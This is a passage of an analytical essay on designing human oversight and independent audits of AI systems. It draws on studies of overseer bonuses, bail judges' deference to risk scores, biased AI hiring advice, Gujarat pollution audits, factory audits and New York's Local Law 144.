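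Projection probably improves detection. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and in laboratory experiments on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Projection makes threats more common and gives screeners immediate feedback. But an airport can't use the hit rate on projected threats to measure how much projection helps, because it has no such rate from before it introduced the system. To measure the effect on real threats, it would have to send testers through with dummy weapons and compare checkpoints with and without projection.

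Screeners' hit rates can also rise without the screeners getting better at finding real guns. They may learn to recognise the pictures in a small library, or notice that a projected gun sits oddly in the bag. Testing them only on familiar weapons also can't show whether they would recognise a new kind of bomb.

Individual scores are imprecise too. If a screener finds 40 of 50 projected threats, her true hit rate could be from about 67% to 89%. An airport that based bonuses on such a small sample would mostly be rewarding luck.

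If a hospital copied the method and a radiologist accepted a planted false bleed, the hospital would also have to remove the mistake from the patient's report before a doctor acted on it. Baggage screening avoids this problem because a projected gun isn't really in the bag. Mixing old scans into the normal list would be safer, if the hospital could make them look current.

Planted errors also give people practice. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised on missed alarms were much less likely to overlook the next one. A hospital that introduced planted errors and a bonus together therefore couldn't tell whether any improvement in detection came from the practice or the bonus.

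### When bonuses produce false alarms

Paying people for caught errors could, in theory, lead them to mark correct answers as wrong. Suppose the AI answers only yes or no, 5% of cases contain planted errors, and the bonus for catching one is $24.50. An overseer who reverses every answer without looking earns about $1.25 a case, while an honest checker earns only enough to cover her effort. Yin and colleagues don't address this problem because, in their model, a worker can fail to correct a wrong answer but can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

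The employer can fix this by also including cases where it knows the AI is right, and charging the overseer when she reverses the AI's decision. If such cases make up another 5% of her work, the charge has to be about $25, roughly the same as the bonus. The employer could deduct the charge from her bonus instead of fining her.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared a static bonus with a dynamic one, which targeted the cases where human judgement was likely to add most. The dynamic bonus made people rely less on the AI, even when the AI was clearly better than they were, which supports the objection that bonuses can make people overrule good advice. But in this experiment it still improved the joint performance of people and AI. People also found the task more demanding and completed less of it, so an employer who needs a fixed number of cases done might find the work too slow.

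### Blame and the bail judges of Kentucky

Most overseers don't receive a bonus for each error they catch, but they know that their managers or the public may blame them if something goes wrong. People may also blame them more for wrongly overruling the AI than for wrongly accepting its output. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading, for example, can say that the software misled her, but she has no such excuse if she overrules a correct one.

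Suppose a supervisor gets four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly accepting its output. If she only wants to avoid blame, she should override it only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. A training course might make her better at judging how likely an error is, but it wouldn't lower that threshold.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides some evidence that this kind of protection matters. Albright studied how judges in Kentucky decided on bail, the conditions under which a defendant can stay out of jail before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score. According to the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, the version used from March 2011 to July 2013 ran from 0 to 24 points, with more points for more serious risk factors.

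The judges already saw these scores before June 2011. From that month they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to a newsletter summary, Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). The scoring system didn't change that month, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. (A March 2024 draft put the increase at 50%.) The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about the defendant, so its effect must have come mainly from something else. Albright suggests that it reduced judges' liability for mistakes. In that draft, she calls this "reputational cover" for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who is later arrested for a violent crime.

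She says only that the results are consistent with this explanation. Judges may also have treated the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or as a default that saved them some thought. The remedy depends on the reason. If overseers follow AI advice because it protects them, an employer could promise not to punish reasonable overrides. If they follow it because it is the default, asking them to record their own view first might work better.

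Protection also didn't guarantee lasting change in Kentucky. Law professor Megan Stevenson found that the judges soon went back to their earlier habits (The Intercept, 2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared. The state didn't monitor how judges used the scores and had no penalty for ignoring them. This doesn't show whether penalties would have kept the judges closer to the recommendations, or whether that would have been good.

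### Hiring and lending with biased advice

An overseer also has to decide whose interests she is protecting. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct AI advice that discriminated against some applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant did sums for five minutes. Each also received money from a lender, saw it triple in value, and decided how much to give back.

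The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" adviser could use gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" adviser had no access to either characteristic and was less accurate, at 84.5% compared with about 91.5%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive fair advice, generic advice or none, and told those who got generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at arithmetic or how much that applicant had repaid.

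| Advice | Professionals | Gender bias in their choices | Nationality bias in their choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 460 | In favour of women | In favour of Germans |
| Fair | 474 | None found | Fair advice did not reduce it |
| Generic | 477 | In favour of men | In favour of Germans |

The warning didn't make people more careful. They followed the generic adviser as readily as the fair one, and following it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A warning is very little training, so a proper course might have done more. But the result suggests that telling overseers about a bias doesn't ensure they correct it.

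Even when the adviser graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either adviser. As a result, those with an AI adviser earned no more than those without one.

This result counts somewhat against the theory that people do whatever pays best, but the amounts of money were tiny. In the hiring task, picking an applicant who solved ten more arithmetic problems was worth about €1.70, and only one of the twelve choices counted towards pay. If the researchers selected that choice at random, picking the better applicant was worth about 14 cents per decision on average. The professionals may reasonably have cared more about choosing someone they liked. The experiment also rewarded only performance, so it can't show whether people would have corrected the generic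 adviser if their pay had also depended on fairness.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. These participants saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view, and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflict. That is plausible, but it rests on what 13 volunteers said, not on their choices in the experiment. (Auditors can face a stronger version of this conflict if the company they examine also pays them.)

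The same participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer could provide the guidance in a course, but the feedback requires someone to follow up past decisions. Without it, overseers who want to make good decisions can't tell whether they are making them.

### Whether professional norms can replace pay

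Another objection is that the payment models are based on the wrong motive. Radiologists and judges don't usually expect a bonus for each mistake they prevent. They check because they care about the outcome, or because they think checking is part of the job.

The simplified model can include caring about the outcome. A radiologist who values preventing a failure at V dollars will check without a bonus as long as e·d·V is at least c. At an error rate of 0.1%, V must be at least $1,250, and most doctors surely care more than that about a missed bleed. But the required V rises as errors become rarer, reaching $1.25 million at one error in a million. By contrast, a radiologist who feels a duty to read every scan properly will do so however rare errors are, provided she has the time.

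Knowledge at Wharton claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The evidence so far is less definite. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on about as many code changes as before while their workload doubled, so the amount of careful work stayed about the same. In Taib and colleagues' small test, breast-screening readers caught fewer of the AI's misses when they worked with it, which professional standards evidently didn't fully prevent.

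Professionals can resist an algorithm's recommendations without being offered a bonus. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises research in which bail judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining. But 90% of the judges who could overrule its recommendations did worse than the algorithm. A bonus for finding errors might have made their decisions even worse by encouraging more overrides.

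According to Wharton's summary of a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators, radiologists with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight, and overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. Paying them to try harder wouldn't teach them how to combine two opinions based on overlapping information, but a course might.

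Norms and pay may also affect each other. A radiologist who checks carefully out of duty might resent a $24.50 bonus, or start to treat checking as optional on days when she doesn't need the money. A hospital could test this by planting errors in every department's work and telling all its radiologists which ones they missed, but paying a bonus in only half the departments, chosen at random. If it also randomised which departments received training, it could test training and pay together in a two-by-two trial. The trial would need to continue after the novelty of the bonus had worn off.

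## Auditors: who selects, pays and checks them

A hospital has some reason to want its own radiologists to catch the software's mistakes, because it is responsible for the patients. But if it hires an outside firm to audit how it uses AI, it may prefer a clean report to an accurate one, and it can hire a different firm next year. Even a well-trained auditor can then lose business by finding faults.

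The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control, where researchers can check an auditor's report by measuring the same chimney again.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential for pollution. An outside firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

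On paper, the auditors were well qualified and had good reason to be honest. Each team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) that the plants' pollution audits were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal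 review.

### Four changes for half the plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
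3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a repeat was, but not which readings the engineers would choose.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

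To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, and averaged the results. A perfect auditor scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero. A small weakness of the average is that a reading too high for one pollutant can cancel out one too low for another.

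The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare how truthful auditors were under the two systems.

### The same firms, different reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for smoke particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where engineers found only 19%. They seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They apparently gave even some very clean plants a figure just under the limit, perhaps because making one up was cheaper than measuring.

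The next table covers all the pollutants and follows from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For smoke particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported that 39% of plants were just under the limit, while engineers found that 14% were.

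Better skills can't easily explain this, because the reform included no training. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second also worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to. Some may have sent their best teams to the reformed plants, but even then the new incentives would have led them to use skills they already had.

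### When an honest report leads to cleaner water

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at as many of the 473 plants as they could. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was much smaller and could be due to chance.

The size of the improvement depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They think the high readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations, but the drop shows that the average is uncertain.

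The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases when it was more than ten times the limit.

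So honest audits and penalties seem to work better together, although the experiment didn't vary the penalties. If a regulator commissions excellent audits of AI systems but never acts on them, companies have much less reason to fix what the auditors find.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

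### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues decided that 473 plants were too few to test each part separately.

The bonus started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Auditors' readings at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, with no similar jump at the other plants. This comparison wasn't randomised, so anything else that changed for the reformed plants then could also explain the jump.

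The bonus was also too small to explain honest work by itself. The best auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than auditors' usual practice before. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have made more by inventing the readings and accepting the lowest fee. Those who took real measurements presumably had other reasons too, such as the risk of losing future work.

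Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform complement each other. If the fee rises but nobody repeats the measurements, the auditor can keep the extra money without doing more work. Repeat measurements deter lenient auditing less if the plant still chooses its auditor, since a reputation for leniency wins customers. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

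A simple calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose that honest measurement costs an auditor *c*, and that a bad report loses her future work worth *F* from the plant. If she files a false report, the regulator catches her with probability *q*, and she then loses her certificate, which is worth *D* to her. Honesty pays if

qD ≥ c + F

Suppose *c* is 26,000 rupees, *F* is 20,000 and *D* is 200,000. The auditor is then honest only if her chance of being caught is at least 23%. Random assignment removes *F*, because the plant can no longer dismiss her, and lowers the threshold to 13%. Suppose repeat measurements raise her actual chance of being caught from 1% to 20%. Both changes together make her honest, but neither is enough alone, because 20% is below the original threshold of 23% and 1% is below the new one of 13%.

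If her certificate were worth 300,000 rupees, she would be honest at any chance above about 15%. Repeat measurements would then be enough, and random assignment would add nothing. A regulator that can't stop companies choosing their own auditors might therefore get a similar result from frequent rechecks and heavy penalties, if auditors have enough to lose. The fee matters because a well-paid auditor has more to lose.

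Duflo and colleagues cite one study that did find this kind of interaction. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The Gujarat experiment provides much less evidence about training. All the auditors had certificates, whichever system they worked under, so the experiment shows that reorganisation makes qualified auditors more accurate, but not whether more training would have helped them before or after the reform.

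### Training and experience in factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often hire audit firms to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used a common checklist covering matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

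The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the results. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and how many times the factory had been audited before.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
| --- | --- |
| Each extra course completed by the best-trained member of the team | +0.14 |
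| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly +0.5 |
| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | −0.6 |
| At least one auditor has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team has training in a certification scheme's rules | No clear difference |
| Unannounced visit | +0.2, but possibly due to chance |

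The courses in the first row were the audit firm's own and taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and spotting altered payroll records. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. This is a useful gain, about 15% of the average, but it took seven more courses.

Experience also helped. The published coefficients are rounded, but they imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm reported roughly a fifth more violations than a team where that member had one. The benefit of each extra year shrank, levelling off somewhere between seven and eleven years. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn techniques such as how to detect child labour when the children aren't there on the day. Research on government inspectors suggests that the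 benefit might fade because veterans become more willing to overlook violations they consider minor.

The result for mixed teams has a plausible explanation too. Auditors said that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to women, while some male managers speak more openly to men. The study didn't test this explanation.

### Whether more violations means a better audit

Engineers repeated the measurements in Gujarat, but nobody did the equivalent in the factory study, so a high count could mean that an auditor noticed more real problems or that she was quicker to call something a violation. Short and colleagues interpret higher counts as better auditing. That is reasonable for a skill like spotting altered payrolls, but less obviously so for an auditor who has just learned a long list of rules.

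The audit firm also didn't assign its courses at random. Keen auditors may have signed up for more of them and would have found more violations anyway. Adjusting for age and years of service only partly deals with this. The researchers also used the average training and experience of auditors in the local office as instrumental variables and got similar results. This check helps, but offices that train their staff more may also manage them better.

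More training courses were associated with more reported violations in ordinary audits, without any change in who chose or paid the auditor. If the estimate for training is roughly right, this is evidence against the strong claim that training helps only alongside redesign. But the study can't show whether the factories became safer as a result.

It also doesn't show whether training helps more when the buyer pays, because the main statistical model assumes that each course raises the count by the same percentage regardless of who pays. The researchers could test this assumption with the same data by estimating the effect of training separately for buyer-paid and supplier-paid audits.

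### Who pays and who chooses

When the supplier paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations. By these estimates, having the buyer pay instead would increase reported violations about as much as four extra training courses. It might also cost less, since someone has to pay for the audit either way.

The 8% effect is much smaller than the 80% reduction in false reports in Gujarat. The studies measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but there is also good reason to expect a smaller effect in the factory audits. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even when the supplier paid, an audit firm that wanted more work from those brands had a reason to satisfy them. In Gujarat, the plant controlled both the fee and the choice of auditor. I suspect the power to choose the auditor biases audits more than the payment itself, but testing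 this would require changing one without the other.

Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is a popular compromise because they can still choose who audits them. Short and colleagues recommend regularly rotating individual auditors, since teams with a returning member reported 4% fewer violations. But rotation is unlikely to be enough, because a new auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same reason to be lenient as the old one. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and their reports were still largely made up.

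Rotation can also slow audits. Several audit managers told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back makes an audit quicker because they already know the site. Familiarity probably matters even more at an AI developer with complicated internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for longer than a year if she needs a long time to understand a client.

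Clients could influence the make-up of audit teams but rarely tried. Short and colleagues interviewed managers at audit firms, who chose auditors mainly for their language skills and availability, along with some minimum training. None said they considered gender, and few worried about sending auditors back to factories they already knew.

### What a certificate shows

Employers and regulators often judge auditors by their certificates because these are easy to check. Neither study gives much reason to rely on them.

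In the factory study, teams with more training in a certification scheme's rules didn't report clearly more violations, and neither did teams with a graduate degree. Only the audit firm's own courses in practical skills made a clear difference. This is indirect evidence about certificates for auditors, because the scheme training taught people to apply a standard to a factory but didn't necessarily test whether they were good at it.

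The Gujarat auditors held certificates that the regulator could revoke, yet nearly 30% of their readings were false reports of compliance. Certification may have kept out people who couldn't measure pollution at all, but the experiment had no uncertified auditors for comparison.

A certificate for the organisation under audit can be just as misleading. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Short and colleagues recount that some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard. The case does not show whether the auditors lacked skill, time or the will to report what they saw.

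A body that certifies AI auditors could test whether certified auditors are more accurate than uncertified ones. It could plant errors in a system, have both groups audit it, and compare how many errors each group finds and how often each reports a fault that isn't there. Even a good result would only show what auditors can do in a test, and the Gujarat auditors would probably have done well in one.

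### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell job applicants about the software.

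The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, because regulators may investigate it as possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

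In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Gerchick et al. (2025) searched more widely and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

The numbers are not proof that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

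Suppose two hospitals use identical software to score applicants for nursing jobs. One gives the score more weight than anything else, so the law requires an audit. The other says it gives the score and the interview equal weight, so it doesn't need one. Neither applicants nor researchers can check this claim. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such software, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

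### Why nearly all the published results looked good

Nearly all the audits that the student investigators found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. A published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer with a 1% chance of the maximum fine would expect to lose only about $5,500 a year by not publishing.

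This resembles the readings just below the pollution limit in Gujarat, where most results also met the standard. When engineers there measured again, they found that many of the reports were false. As far as the two studies of New York's published audits show, nobody has systematically repeated those audits, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from fair software, lenient auditors or employers hiding bad results.

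Better training for auditors would probably do little about this, because dividing one selection rate by another isn't difficult. The employer decides whether the software needs an audit and whether anyone sees the result, and those decisions matter most.

Training might help more if auditors had better access to the software they audit. Most employers rent it from a vendor. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to how the software works or to its training data. An auditor who sees only the results can't look for the cause of a low ratio, even if she knows how. The law puts its duties on employers, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

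### The Comptroller checks the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

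*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT vendor, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the department's work and found at least 17, which suggests that the department missed most of the problems. However, the post is a weak source and urges readers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Some of the 17 might also not be violations, given how much the law leaves to employers.

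The post also says that the department received only two complaints in two years. *Null Compliance* had explained why complaints would be rare. Enforcement depends on applicants coming forward, but applicants who never receive a notice don't know that software scored them, and those who do know can't tell whether the law covers that software. A small number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how many employers comply.

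New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits itself. Law firms expect stricter enforcement. More inspections could reveal employers that ignore the law, but they wouldn't change who chooses the auditor or what the auditor can see.

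Illinois instead prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in them, under amendments to its Human Rights Act in force since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A ban gives employers a direct reason to avoid discrimination, which an audit with no minimum score does not give them. But someone still has to detect the discrimination, and that is hard for a job applicant who sees only her own rejection.

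### Five questions about an audit

The table compares these arrangements by who selects the auditor, who pays, what she can see, what qualifications she needs and who checks her work.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Factory audits | New York bias audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects | The plant | Random assignment | Usually the buyer chooses the audit firm, which picks the team | The employer |
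| Who pays | The plant, at a price they agree | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The buyer or the supplier | The employer |
| Access | Three visits a year, with the auditor's own measurements | The same | Site visits, including contact with workers | Often no direct access to the vendor's software or training data |
| Qualifications | Degrees and a certificate from the regulator | The same | In-house courses, and a qualified lead auditor on each team | An independent expert with no financial stake in the company or the result |
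| Who checks | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | No independent repeat audits in the study | The city department, which has reviewed some employers |

New York's arrangement is closest to the old system in Gujarat. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract next year has an interest in the result even if she owns no shares in the company. The rule would be stronger if it also stopped employers from choosing their own auditors.

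New York's auditors also have less access than Gujarat's did, and the city doesn't certify them. Certification shouldn't come first just because it is the easiest gap to fill. The Gujarat plants show that certificates can achieve little when the company under audit chooses its auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work.

### Repeating an audit of software

Some parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to apply to AI. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same records in an afternoon, without visiting anyone. The city could have this done for a random 20% of audits and publish the results for each audit firm. Employers would have to keep the records, and vendors would have to keep a copy of the software as it was on the day of the audit, so that an audit firm couldn't blame any difference on an update.

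Advance notice would be a problem in either case. Plants in both systems knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. A vendor could likewise give the auditor a more carefully tuned version of its software than the one its customers use. Drawing the records from decisions the employer has already made would prevent this.

Rechecking an audit is harder when it depends on judgement. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether an AI developer tested its system thoroughly enough, and paying them for agreement might only teach them to write similar reports. Testing auditors with deliberately planted errors would avoid this problem.

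Random assignment also requires enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than there were plants to audit. If only three or four firms understand a certain type of AI system, and some of them also advise the companies that build it, assigning them at random can't make audits much more independent. Training more auditors would make random assignment possible in such a market, and random assignment would give the new auditors work without requiring them to please a client first.

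A regulator could test this with a two-by-two trial. It would randomly offer half of the auditors a course in finding faults, and randomly assign half of the companies to a reformed system in which the regulator picks and pays the auditor and repeats some of the auditor's work. Each auditor would work under only one system, to keep the groups separate. With 473 companies, as in Gujarat, each of the four groups would contain about 118. That would be too few to separate the effects of choosing, paying and rechecking. It could be enough to detect a large interaction between training and the reformed system, but perhaps not a small one.
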